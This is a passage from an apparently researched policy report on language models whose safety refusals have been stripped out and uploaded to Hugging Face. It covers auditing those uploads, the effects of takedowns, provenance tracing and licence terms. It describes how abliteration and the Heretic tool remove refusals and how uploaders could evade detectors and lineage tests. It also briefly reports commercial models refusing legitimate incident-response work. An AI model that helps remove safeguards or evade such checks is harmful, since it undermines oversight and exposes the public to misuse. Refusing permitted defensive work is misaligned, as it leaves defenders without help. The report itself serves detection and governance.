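| Standard abliteration | 0.15 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.1 | Flagged |
| Refusal removed along several directions | 0.75 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Flagged |
| Ordinary fine-tune | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.8 | Not flagged |
| Model edited to refuse more | 1.05 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 | Wrongly flagged |

If the hub used only the activation gap, it would miss the upload in the second row. Heretic, a popular abliteration tool, can remove refusal along several directions at once, and a gap measured along one direction picks up only part of that change. The gap can also miss changes in models that write out their reasoning before answering. The auditor measures activations at the end of the prompt, but these models may decide whether to refuse later, during their reasoning. In both cases the weight change is still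 concentrated in a few directions, so E₁ stays high.

The last row shows that E₁ can't distinguish removing refusals from adding them. In one check, extra safety training raised an abliterated model's refusal rate to 100%, compared with 12% for a similar model without that training, but E₁ was still 1.0. Bao and colleagues' score might help, since it stayed much lower when the training had taught refusal, but they tested it only on models they had fine-tuned themselves, not on a hub's uploads.

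### How well the audit separates the two groups

The study tested the audit on 94 public models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including versions of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model. The safeguards had been removed from 57 of them, and a separate model had confirmed that these 57 gave unsafe answers. The other 37 were benign derivatives: 26 fine-tunes, nine merges of several models, and two models trained to follow instructions.

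The combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, which means that a randomly chosen stripped model would score higher than a randomly chosen benign one about 95% of the time. Chance would be 50%. The AUROC was 0.84 for the activation gap alone and 0.90 for the weight signal alone.

AUROC measures how well a score ranks models, but a hub also has to choose a threshold. The study chose the one with the largest difference between the shares of stripped and benign models flagged. To see whether this threshold would work on unfamiliar models, it left out each model family in turn, set the threshold on the rest, and tested it on the family left out. The table shows the results, including two versions of AMS.

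| Method | Stripped models detected | Benign models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 90% | 11% |
| Activation gap alone | 83% | 27% |
| Weight signal alone | 72% | 11% |
| AMS, compared with the original | 42% | 20% |
| AMS, without the original | 35% | 6% |

Combining the signals catches more stripped models than the weight signal alone, which misses more than a quarter of them at the same false-positive rate. The AMS results also suggest that comparing an upload with its original isn't enough, and that what the auditor compares matters a lot.

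The 11% is a rough estimate because it represents four of only 37 benign models. The study gives a 95% interval of 3% to 22%, or one to eight models. The interval for the detection rate is 81% to 96%. The model families were also fairly similar, so a model with a new architecture could give quite different results.

### Why most flags would be wrong

An 11% false-positive rate causes few problems in a test where most models have had their safeguards removed, but nearly all models on a hub are benign. Hugging Face says it had more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face (2026)). The roughly 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" in July 2026 would be about three in every 1,000 of that total.

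If 40 out of every 10,000 uploads were stripped of their safeguards, the audit would catch 36 of them at a 90% detection rate. It would also wrongly flag 11% of the other 9,960, or about 1,100 benign models, so only about three in every 100 flags would be right. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the interval.

| False-positive rate | Stripped models flagged | Benign models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
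|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 36 | 299 | 11% |
| 11% | 36 | 1,096 | 3% |
| 22% | 36 | 2,191 | 2% |

Even at the most favourable rate, a hub would get about eight wrong flags for every right one. The real rate could fall outside this range, because the benign models in the study do not represent a hub's usual uploads. They were deliberately chosen as difficult cases from the same families as the stripped models. Merges were particularly hard to classify, so a hub with fewer of them might see fewer false alarms. But the study included no benign models that had been compressed or given extra safety training, and either type could cause more false alarms.

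The calculation also counts models that a hub could find more easily with a keyword search. If 30 of the 40 stripped models are openly labeled as such, the audit is useful only for the other ten. It would catch nine of these and still flag about 1,100 benign models, so fewer than one in 100 of those flags would be correct.

A hub could improve these odds by choosing which models to scan. Suppose it used descriptions and declared origins to select 1,000 uploads, 200 of which had their safeguards removed. The audit would catch 180 of those 200 and wrongly flag 88 of the other 800, so about two-thirds of its flags would be right. This assumes the audit's error rates would be the same for the selected models, which nobody has tested.

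The hub could also run a behavioural test on every flagged model before asking anyone to review it. At three minutes each, testing all 1,132 flagged models in the main example would take one graphics processor about 57 hours. This should remove many of the false alarms, because a benign merge will usually refuse about as often as the models it came from.

### Finding a trustworthy original

Both signals depend on having the right original model, although the audit can tolerate some honest mistakes in choosing it. When the researcher compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with Qwen's version from before chat training, E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, still high enough to flag the model.

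Deliberate deception is a much more serious problem. An uploader who could choose the reference might name another stripped model, and the comparison would then show very little change. The hub therefore needs an attested reference, which it could get by asking each developer to sign a cryptographic hash of its official weights. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the string. The hub could then check that it had the original weights before comparing other models with them.

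For this to work, developers would have to publish signed hashes, and the hub would still have to determine which original an upload came from, which is a separate problem. The hub could often identify the original from the upload's configuration file or by comparing the upload's weights with those of several candidates. But some uploads have unclear origins, and a merged model has more than one parent.

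Even with a trustworthy reference, an owner who knows how the detector works can train a model whose safeguards have been removed to pass the audit. The study describes the audit as a way to sort uploads for review and does not claim it would stop a determined uploader.

### What scanning would cost

Scanning a model requires its full weights, which in 16-bit precision take up about 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters and about 140 gigabytes for one with 70 billion. The researcher used a single workstation with 64 gigabytes of memory and fully processed only 71 of the 273 models in the study's registry. Part of the processing time went to generating answers to confirm which models had their safeguards removed, which a hub would not need to do for every scan.

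Lin and colleagues considered it unrealistic to install and test every model on Hugging Face, since each would take at least ten minutes and the site already had 700,000 language models in June 2024. This would be too much for most research groups, but a large hub has more resources. Testing 2 million models at ten minutes each would take about 333,000 hours of computing, or about $1.7 million at $5 an hour. The largest models would take much longer than ten minutes and need several processors, so the cost could be several times higher.

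New uploads would be easier to scan. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. At ten minutes per model, two machines could scan 200 a day. The hub would need to measure each original model's activation gap only once, and could compare the weights one matrix at a time instead of loading both models in full. But at an 11% false-positive rate, the Qwen uploads alone would produce about 22 wrong flags a day, and reviewing them could easily cost more than the scanning.

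Compressing an abliterated model would probably lower its E₁ and make it harder to detect. Storing each weight in about four bits instead of 16 requires rounding, which changes almost all the weights slightly, in no consistent direction. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj found that more than half of the safety-modified models he identified used GGUF, a file format designed for running models on consumer hardware. Many of these files are compressed to about four bits per weight.

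The activation gap may be less sensitive to compression. In a test by AMS's developer, compressing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to four bits changed the separation between harmful and harmless prompts by no more than 4.4%. The test covered only one model, and it used a different measure from ρ. A hub could sometimes avoid the problem by scanning the uncompressed model and applying the result to its compressed copies, if it knew which files were copies.

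### What a flag justifies

A correct flag shows that a model no longer refuses harmful requests. That doesn't necessarily make the model dangerous, since the danger also depends on the information it can provide. The study used a second model to judge the answers of 59 models, and its verdicts differed from the first judge's on four of them. Three of those four complied with harmful requests but produced nothing that the second judge rated as harmful.

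Stripped models have legitimate users besides security researchers. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that such models can also help catch criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, said that law enforcement might use one to simulate possible attacks. A scan of the weights cannot show whether the uploader had any of these users in mind.

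Because many flags would be wrong, the first response should be a review. The audit's protocol recommends this and gives the reviewer both signals along with the total. A model with a high E₁ and a normal activation gap might be a merge or a model with extra safety training, while a low gap would be stronger evidence that someone had removed its refusals. The review should start in private. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion, so using that process for automatic flags would publicly and falsely accuse about 1,100 people in the example above.

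A label is easy to justify once a reviewer has confirmed the result. The company Protect AI already scans models on Hugging Face for malicious code. Users can see the results before they download a model, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. A similar label for missing safeguards would help a business looking for an ordinary chat model avoid one with a misleading name and no safeguards. Hugging Face already has a "Not-For-All-Audience" label, but Lin and colleagues found it on only 16.5% of the uncensored models they identified.

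A label would do little to discourage people who want a model with its safeguards removed, and might even help them find one. A hub could instead restrict access. Stokel-Walker reports that one abliterated version of GLM-5.3 is available only to users who accept certain conditions. If the hub also required users to verify their identity, security researchers could still get the model, and the hub would have a record of who downloaded it.

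Under Hugging Face's current rules, a scan can't provide enough evidence to remove a model, because the rules depend on what the model was designed for. The weights don't reveal that, but the uploader's description often does. Stokel-Walker found a GLM-5.3 derivative advertised as "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose makers said they had tested it by generating working keyloggers and ransomware. A moderator could decide that case by reading the page. To remove models based on a scan alone, a hub would first have to ban all models whose safeguards have been removed, including those that security researchers use.

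## What does taking down a detected model achieve?

If a hub banned stripped models, a moderator could easily delete one. But other people may already have copied it, and anyone with the developer's weights can make another. Removal achieves more when few copies remain and the model is hard to replace.

### How a stripped model spreads

10a Labs searched Hugging Face uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026. It distinguished producers, who remove a model's safeguards, from redistributors, who convert the stripped models into formats that are easier to run. At least 1,055 producers had uploaded 3,471 stripped models, and at least 1,011 redistributors had uploaded 8,164 compressed copies. Only 24% of the producers also redistributed models.

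Compression lets many more people use a model. At four bits per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. 10a Labs argues that application developers can't use a stripped model at scale until someone compresses and copies it.

Making stripped models also became much easier during the period. Until late 2025, a producer needed some knowledge of a model's internals. Then Weidmann released Heretic, which strips a model with a single command. Producers uploaded about 89 stripped models a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Heretic accounted for 54% of new stripped models in early 2026. The other 46% would come to about 155 a month, still well above the earlier rate, so either something else also raised production or some producers used Heretic without saying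 so.

All these figures depend on what a keyword search can find and on a single round of sorting by GPT-5. They count uploads rather than distinct sets of weights, so a model that a redistributor offers in two formats may appear twice.

### What a deletion leaves behind

When a hub deletes a producer's upload, an average of about 2.4 copies remain, since the 3,471 stripped models have 8,164 copies in total. Other accounts have made roughly 1,800 compressed copies of the 192 models from huihui-ai, a prolific producer, or about nine per model. Excluding huihui-ai, the average falls to about 1.9.

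The number of copies per model could vary widely around this average, since 10a Labs does not report how many stripped models have no copies. If half had none, deleting those would remove them from the hub completely, while the other half would average nearly five copies each. A hub would then achieve most by acting early, because redistributors work from producers' public uploads. It could hold each new upload until a scan finished, but at detectors' current false-positive rates, this would also delay many harmless models.

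The next table applies several possible deletions to the uploads that 10a Labs counted.

| What the hub deletes | Uploads deleted | Producers' uploads left | Compressed copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| huihui-ai's stripped models | 192 | 3,279 | 8,164 |
| Stripped models from the 22 largest producers | about 1,080 | about 2,390 | 8,164 |
| Stripped models from every producer | 3,471 | 0 | 8,164 |
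| Compressed copies from the three largest redistributors | 4,205 | 3,471 | 3,959 |

Deleting all 3,471 stripped models in the study would also have only a temporary effect. At 338 uploads a month, producers would replace them in just over ten months.

### Producers or redistributors?

A hub that wants to remove as many files as possible should start with the redistributors. Three accounts, mradermacher (2,905 uploads), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364), made 52% of the compressed copies. Production is far more scattered, with the 22 largest producers making only 31% of the stripped models and 61% of producers uploading just one. 10a Labs concludes that changes at a few redistributors would affect availability more than comparable action against producers.

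This is right about the number of files, but availability may not fall for long. The producers' uploads would remain, and compressing them again is largely mechanical. Another redistributor, tensorblock, is a three-person service that converts models automatically. The mradermacher team takes public requests and has about 3,000 discussions on its request pages, so if it stopped, other redistributors would know which models people wanted. How quickly they would take over is unknown.

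Sokhansanj found that four-bit models were widespread but that people downloaded full-precision and 16-bit models most, although his categories are rough because he counted any model with no sign of compression as full precision. If this pattern holds, deleting a producer's uncompressed upload may inconvenience more people than one would expect from the number of copies. It would also affect anyone who wants to train or merge the model further, since rounding the weights to four bits discards information.

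Suspending a redistributor's whole account can harm many users who have done nothing wrong. RichardErkhov's account had converted more than 26,000 models, of which 364 were stripped copies. Deleting only the stripped copies would spare people who use the other models, but it would be more work for moderators.

Hugging Face also has no control over copies on other sites. Many people get models through Ollama, a program with its own registry that downloads and runs models on the user's computer. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended stripped models. The instructions for 43% of them mentioned Ollama, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family of models powered 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama offers it by default. If Hugging Face deleted all its Dolphin files, people could still get the models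 from Ollama.

### The Triangle104 removal

In one large removal, Triangle104's profile and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs' data collection. The account had specialised in models stripped of their safeguards, which it chose by searching for words that indicate such models. 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face removed the account for breaking a rule or the owner deleted it.

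The 936 lost copies were 11% of the total. Even if nobody replaced them, the average number of copies per stripped model would fall only from 2.4 to 2.1. Triangle104 also hadn't made the underlying models, so in many cases the producer's upload was probably still available.

10a Labs states that the 936 copies "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem". This is plausible, but the study does not report how many of the 936 it found elsewhere, and it did not measure downloads, so it cannot show whether people who used to get models from Triangle104 switched to another account or stopped looking.

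To find out what a takedown achieves, a researcher would need to track total downloads of the same models, across all accounts, before and after the removal. In Sokhansanj's data, the top 5% of accounts received more than 60% of downloads. This suggests the study would be worthwhile, because removing a popular account could matter more than its share of uploads implies. But Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and someone who runs a model on a new rented machine each day may download it each day, so a fall in downloads would not translate directly into a fall in users.

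### What Hugging Face's policy allows

Hugging Face can already remove stripped models. Its content policy, dated April 10, 2025, lets it remove content, disable access to it, and suspend or close accounts. Uploaders who disagree can complain to the company or go to a certified body that settles disputes out of court. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, last captured the policy in October 2026.

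The policy's rule against content designed for hacking depends on purpose, so it is hard to apply to most stripped models. Another clause requires users, before uploading a model, to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. A person who deliberately removes a model's refusals seems unlikely to have done this. However, ConductAtlas indexes the clause as one for Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone. The policy also allows Hugging Face to moderate further types of content as machine learning advances, so the company could act against stripped models without a new rule.

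Hugging Face has acted selectively. The GLM-5.3 derivative that it took down in October came from an account called Audnai, according to Stokel-Walker. A version with the same name, minus the words "for offensive cyber", stayed online, and Audnai said this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Audnai also continued to offer an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. Other accounts openly advertised stripped models for cyberattacks, including a version of DeepSeek-4.1 and a huihui-ai model labelled "CyberStrike-OffSec". Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left others.

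If models are removed because their descriptions state their purpose, an uploader can avoid removal by writing a blander description, without changing the weights. This would also make detection harder, since keyword searches work only while uploaders are open about what they have done.

Hugging Face has enforced its rules unevenly before. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the hub removed models for generating songs in the Chinese president's voice but kept ones that did essentially the same for Joe Biden. Hugging Face says it moderates by analysing the tensions in each context. This leaves room for judgement but makes it hard for uploaders to predict what the company will remove.

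### The Nvidia purchase

Nvidia may soon be responsible for these decisions. On September 3, 2026, the chipmaker announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, chief executive Jensen Huang (2026) promised that the hub would stay open to models "from every model builder" and said that Nvidia could help improve the hub's safety and model evaluation. He did not mention stripped models, and his promises could support either a permissive or a stricter policy.

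Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. In late October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on December 4 that the company still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Nvidia could afford to scan every upload, but it would still have to decide what to do with the models that a scan found.

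### When one hub bans a model and another hosts it

An earlier mass removal by Civitai, a site that hosts image-generating models, gives some idea of what might follow a ban. Many of the site's models are small adapters that make a larger model draw a particular person, and some people used them to create sexual images of celebrities without their consent. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, under which it deleted at least 50,000 models.

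Users had started organising an archive before the deletions. Civitai had given uploaders short notice, and hundreds of people joined a chat channel to save the models. Some shared software that copied them to Hugging Face in batches. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported finding more than 5,000 of them there. The archivists had given the copies names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. On a separate website, a user could enter a model's old name, old link or file hash and get a link to the new copy.

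These figures suggest that about a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face. Both numbers are minimums, and other models may have been uploaded to sites that nobody checked, so the true share still available could be much higher. Still, the ban seems to have made the models harder to find, because a person who wanted one now had to know that the archive existed instead of just searching Civitai.

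Hugging Face could have found the copies without a sophisticated detector. The researchers who tracked Civitai's deletions had a list of the hashes, and an unchanged file keeps its hash when someone renames it. A hub can use such a list to block exact copies as people upload them. This would work less well against stripped language models, because compressing a model gives it a new hash.

Hugging Face responded slowly, even though its policy bans sexual content created without explicit consent, a clearer rule than it has for stripped models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found many of the models still online more than a week after 404 Media's report. When Transformer's reporter sent Hugging Face a list of links, the company removed only some of the models and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded the most. A spokesperson said the company's team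 was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and encouraged people to report it.

Language models stripped of their refusals would probably survive a ban more easily than adapters for particular celebrities. If every copy of a celebrity adapter vanished, a user would have to collect photographs and train it again. A stripped model usually has an official original that anyone can still download, and removing its refusals with Heretic can take as little as a few minutes, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Archivists would therefore have less need to save stripped copies. Very large models need expensive hardware to edit, so losing a finished copy would matter more to users.

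A strict ban could also reduce what defenders can see. If producers moved to private file-sharing or to hubs that do no scanning, the same models would still circulate, but fewer people could examine them. 10a Labs already excludes several such channels from its counts, including the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee, private repositories and direct downloads.

### Should a hub host stripped models at all?

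Weidmann makes the broadest case for leaving stripped models up. He told NPR that AI models are tools, like search engines, and that criminals will use them as they use other tools. He objects to a handful of companies deciding which answers are acceptable. He argues that it would "lock in power structures forever" if only powerful people had unrestricted models. He was also preparing to keep Heretic available in case hubs started removing stripped models.

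A more practical argument is that refusals get in the way of legitimate work. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's network. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, recounts that the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but they refused to process real attack data. He recommends that security teams prepare an open model on their own machines in advance. The model in his account was unmodified, so the incident supports having open-weight models that refuse less, but it does not show that defenders need models with no refusals.

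*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. He still thinks distributing them freely creates obvious risks. He told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished models to everyone is different. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic" because they give advanced abilities to people regardless of their intentions.

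何 reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, believes that the potential benefits of stripped models do not outweigh the risks, and that whoever releases one loses control of it. Samuel Hunter, the counterterrorism researcher, worries about the tone of these models' answers as well as the information in them. Some respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful encouragement, which he fears could push an isolated person further towards violence.

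Much of the disagreement is about whom a removal would affect. Experts can strip a model's safeguards without help, so taking down the finished copies does little to stop skilled criminals or skilled security researchers. It would mainly affect people who can download a model but would not edit one. Heretic has made that group smaller by making editing easier, but it is still the group that matters most to a counterterrorism researcher worried about impulsive amateurs.

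Evidence about what people do with stripped models would help to settle this, but there is little of it. Weidmann says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. 10a Labs classified 25% of the 1,643 applications it found as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or generating malware, and the other 75% as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest category, at 37%, and cybersecurity tools made up 16%. These numbers fit neither the claim that nearly all users are researchers nor the claim that most are criminals, but they cover only people who publish their code, and criminals have good reasons not to.

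Andrew Arditi, whose research laid the foundations for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for a middle way that lets people customise a model without either leaving every decision to its developer or removing almost all its safeguards. A hub can't supply that by itself, because it hosts whatever people make, but it has options between ignoring a stripped model and deleting it.

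### Steps short of removal

The mildest measure is a label, such as Hugging Face's "Not-For-All-Audience" label, which displays a message before the page opens. ConductAtlas points out that users can click through this message. The label gives visitors information about the model but does not verify who they are.

A hub could also ask the uploader to make changes. In the public discussion *Illegal or restricted content*, Hugging Face staff member no-mad told the owner of an image application about several reports and asked for guardrails to prevent illegal uploads. An application's owner can respond to such a request by adding a filter. For a model stripped of its refusals, the request would mean restoring them, which would defeat the purpose of the upload, although the owner could still correct a misleading description or restrict access.

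Gating a model, or restricting access to it, has the same main weakness as deletion. Sokhansanj notes that people who rehost a model may not keep the original host's login requirement, so users can avoid having their downloads tracked. Gating a huihui-ai model would accomplish little if users could easily find nine ungated copies by searching. The hub would have to gate every copy it could identify.

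Leaving stripped models out of the hub's search results and popular lists might affect more people than taking them down, with less effort, though anyone with a direct link could still download them. 10a Labs provides some indirect evidence. New applications built on stripped models increased from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before Heretic existed and coincided with improvements to Ollama that made the models easier to install. If convenience drove the increase, making models harder to find should reduce their use. But the timing doesn't prove that Ollama was the cause, and the Civitai archive shows how quickly a motivated community can build its own index.

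Hugging Face could also approach the redistributors directly. If the mradermacher team agreed to decline requests for stripped models, that would cut off the source of 36% of the compressed copies without any deletions, and the team could continue its other work. It would not need a detector to identify models whose producers openly say they removed the safeguards. But the team would have to be willing to cooperate, and by 10a Labs' count, stripped models make up most of its uploads.

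## Can a modified model be traced to its maker, and which rules then apply?

Taking down a stripped model does not hold its maker responsible. To do that, an investigator has to link the model to the original it came from and to the account that uploaded it, and then link the account to a person. The weights provide evidence only for the link to the original. The other two links depend on records, and someone who makes a model on a private machine and shares it privately may leave no records with any company.

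The original developer usually can't fill this gap. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers who release weights can no longer trace misuse to its source. Some contributors work at Z.ai, and people have stripped the safeguards from its GLM-5.3 model.

### Comparing two models' weights

Developers start training from random numbers, so two models with the same design end up with very different weights even if they learn from similar data. Fine-tuning usually changes existing weights only a little. An examiner can therefore look for shared ancestry by measuring how similar two sets of weights are.

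Comparing the two model files directly works well when nobody has tried to disguise the derivative. But a person can rearrange a model's internal values without affecting its answers, which makes the files look much less alike. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) designed a score that such rearrangement doesn't change.

Each layer of a language model includes a step that uses one matrix, W_in, to turn the activations into a longer list of hidden values. Another matrix, W_out, turns that list into a correction, which the layer adds to the running activations. The examiner multiplies the two matrices:

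M = W_out W_in

If someone shuffles the hidden values with a matrix P, then W_in becomes P W_in and W_out becomes W_out Pᵀ. Multiplying Pᵀ by P undoes the shuffle, so the product stays the same:

(W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out W_in

Unrelated models also have somewhat similar products, because training tends to build up values along the diagonal of M in any model of this type. The examiner removes this shared pattern by subtracting the average diagonal value:

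R = M − (tr(M) / d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The examiner then calculates the cosine between the two models' versions of R at each layer and averages the results. The score is 1 for identical models and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Suppose M has rows (−3, 2) and (0, −1) in the original model, and rows (−1, 1) and (2, −3) in an unrelated one. The cosine between them is 0.55, which could suggest shared ancestry. Subtracting the average diagonal value, −2 in both, from each diagonal entry leaves rows (−1, 2) and (0, 1) for the original and (1, 1) and (2, −1) for the unrelated model, and the cosine falls to 0. A fine-tuned copy with rows (−3.2, 2.1) and (0.1, −0.8) would have a cosine of 0.997 with the original after the same subtraction.

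To set a threshold, the examiner scores the original against several models that other developers trained independently. A suspect model counts as related only if it scores higher than all of them. The table shows Thakur and Khoury's results for language models of about 30 million parameters.

| Model compared with the original | Average score |
|---|---|
| Copy compressed to 8 or 6 bits per weight | 0.999 |
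| Copy fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter, which was then added to the weights | 0.998 |
| Copy trained further for one pass through the data | 0.980 |
| Copy with 30% to 70% of its weights removed | 0.937 |
| New model trained to imitate the original's answers | 0.002 |
| Independently trained model | 0.003 |

The test separated related from unrelated models perfectly, with no related model scoring below 0.855 and no unrelated one above 0.004. It also worked on a few full-size models. Compared with Llama-2 7B, Meta's chat version scored 0.995 and a fine-tune called Vicuna scored 0.996. Code Llama, which Meta had trained much further on computer code, scored only 0.336. Seven models with the same dimensions but independent origins scored no more than 0.0004.

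Thakur and Khoury did not test abliteration, but it should hardly affect the score because it removes only one direction from a space with 4,096 dimensions in a typical 8-billion-parameter model.

Models merged from different ancestors are harder to trace. A lineage test's score reflects roughly how much the merged model shares with the original, but it can't show which parts came from which ancestor. Casper and colleagues list mixed ancestry as an unsolved problem. They also note that charting the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons, so lineage tests are better suited to investigating one suspect model than to surveying a whole hub.

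Another limitation is that the score is the same in both directions, so it shows that two models are related but not which came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) addresses the question of order. One clue is that fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, so a model that assigns a set of examples a much higher probability than its relative does may be the later of the two. For a derivative of a famous model, publication dates will usually show which came first.

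Weight evidence can survive a lot of ordinary modification. *SELF* (2025) tested a different fingerprint, based on the singular values and eigenvalues of the weights, and found that Llama-2 7B stayed recognisable even after fine-tuning heavy enough to damage its performance. But someone who knows how a lineage test works can deliberately weaken the evidence. In one of Thakur and Khoury's small test networks, an attack lowered the score to the level of unrelated models while reducing performance by 1.5%. Pushing the score reliably below that level reduced performance by 12%.

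### Comparing two models' answers

An examiner can't compare weights if a company keeps a derivative on its own servers and sells access to it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) proposes a test for this situation that requires only sending prompts.

The examiner sends the same short, random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and several control models from other developers. The prompts avoid predictable continuations, such as the next word of "To be or not to", which almost any model would get right. The examiner records only the first token of each answer. The suspect's first tokens must match the possible parent's more often than they match those of any control model, by more than chance can explain.

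Suppose the examiner sends 1,000 prompts. The suspect agrees with its possible parent on 620 of them and with the closest control model on 480. A standard test for comparing two shares gives:

z = (0.62 − 0.48) / √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) ≈ 6.3

Here 0.55 is the average of the two shares, and 0.45 is one minus that average. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance. If the suspect had agreed with the possible parent on only 500 prompts, z would be about 0.9. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 19% of the time, so the examiner could not conclude anything. The full method also applies a stricter standard when there are more control models, because more comparisons make a chance result more likely.

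Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 Hugging Face models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. The test found 80% to 90% of the models that were derived from another, and 5% to 10% of its positive results were wrong. This is accurate enough to justify investigating a company's claim that it trained a model from scratch, but the false positives make the test less suitable as the sole basis for an accusation.

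Some errors come from the choice of control models. Two medical models from different developers may agree often because they learned from similar material, and that agreement will look suspicious if the examiner compares them only with general chatbots. The researchers also assumed that the suspect's maker doesn't know about the test. A maker who knows about it could alter the model's answers to reduce the agreement.

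### Planting a mark before release

A developer can make a model easier to identify by putting a mark in its weights before publishing them. In older methods, the developer often trains the model to give a set response to a secret question, then asks a suspect model the same question. Later fine-tuning can easily disrupt the response.

Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, encode the owner's private signature across the model's answers to many ordinary yes-or-no questions. The encoding is designed to let the owner recover the signature even if some answers change.

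A simple repetition code can help a signature survive later modifications. Suppose five questions carry each bit of the signature, and the owner takes the majority answer. If modifications flip each answer independently with a probability of 10%, the majority would give the wrong bit only about 0.9% of the time.

In tests on three open-weight models, Hong and colleagues recovered the signature after fine-tuning, compression, merging and the removal of some weights. Earlier marks were less durable. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey of watermarks for image classifiers in which no scheme reliably survived both fine-tuning and the removal of weights. Casper and colleagues warn that even robust marks remain vulnerable to combinations of modifications or to training a new model on the marked model's answers.

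Developers also have to plant the mark before release, and few seem to do so. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families and found no mention of provenance techniques. Developers may have used such techniques without reporting them, but a secret mark would help other investigators only if the developer agreed to check for it.

### From the model to a person

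Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same file, so a planted mark or lineage score gives the same result no matter who modified the model. If two hobbyists apply the same abliteration tool to the same Qwen model with the same settings, even their changes may be almost identical.

A developer could put a different mark in each customer's copy, which would show whose copy someone had modified. But the developer would have to control every download, and once a customer shared a copy, other people's derivatives of it would carry that customer's mark. The method therefore suits a private preview better than a public release.

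An investigator has to rely on the hub's upload records to link a model to an account. These records show who supplied the file, but that may not be the person who made it. A copy uploaded by a redistributor such as mradermacher has much the same ancestry as the producer's upload. The distinction between supplier and maker matters because some rules apply to anyone who supplies a model and others only to the person who modified it.

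Linking the account to a person requires other evidence, such as an email address, login records or payment details. The hub may hand these over if a court orders it or the police ask, but a free account can have a false name and a disposable email address. A hosted fine-tuning provider is more likely to know who paid for a job.

Police who seize a suspect's computer may find much better evidence than any signature, including the training data, the program that changed the weights, and messages about why the suspect did it. Comparing file hashes is enough to show whether the model on the computer is identical to the one online. A lineage test is useful only if the files differ.

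### What licences forbid

A developer's licence sets conditions for using and changing a model. These conditions vary so much that whether the developer has grounds for complaint can depend on which model was modified.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on April 1, 2026, cover the Gemma models that came before Gemma 4 and any derivatives of those models. People who share a derivative must pass on the restrictions, include a copy of the terms and state prominently that they changed the files. Google may end the agreement with anyone who breaks the terms, who must then delete every copy.

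The terms also forbid any use listed in Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, whose February 2024 version includes "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". Abliterating a Gemma model seems to fit, but the maker could argue that "filter" means a separate program that screens prompts and answers, not a refusal the model learned in training. The same clause bans intentionally driving Gemma to act against the policy. That ban may be easier to apply when someone abliterates a model and then uses it to write malware, which the policy also prohibits.

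Google's definition of a Gemma derivative includes a new model trained on Gemma's answers to perform similarly to Gemma. A weight comparison can't detect this link because the new model doesn't inherit Gemma's weights, so Thakur and Khoury's test would classify the two as unrelated. To trace such a model, Google would need to compare the models' answers or find records of the training.

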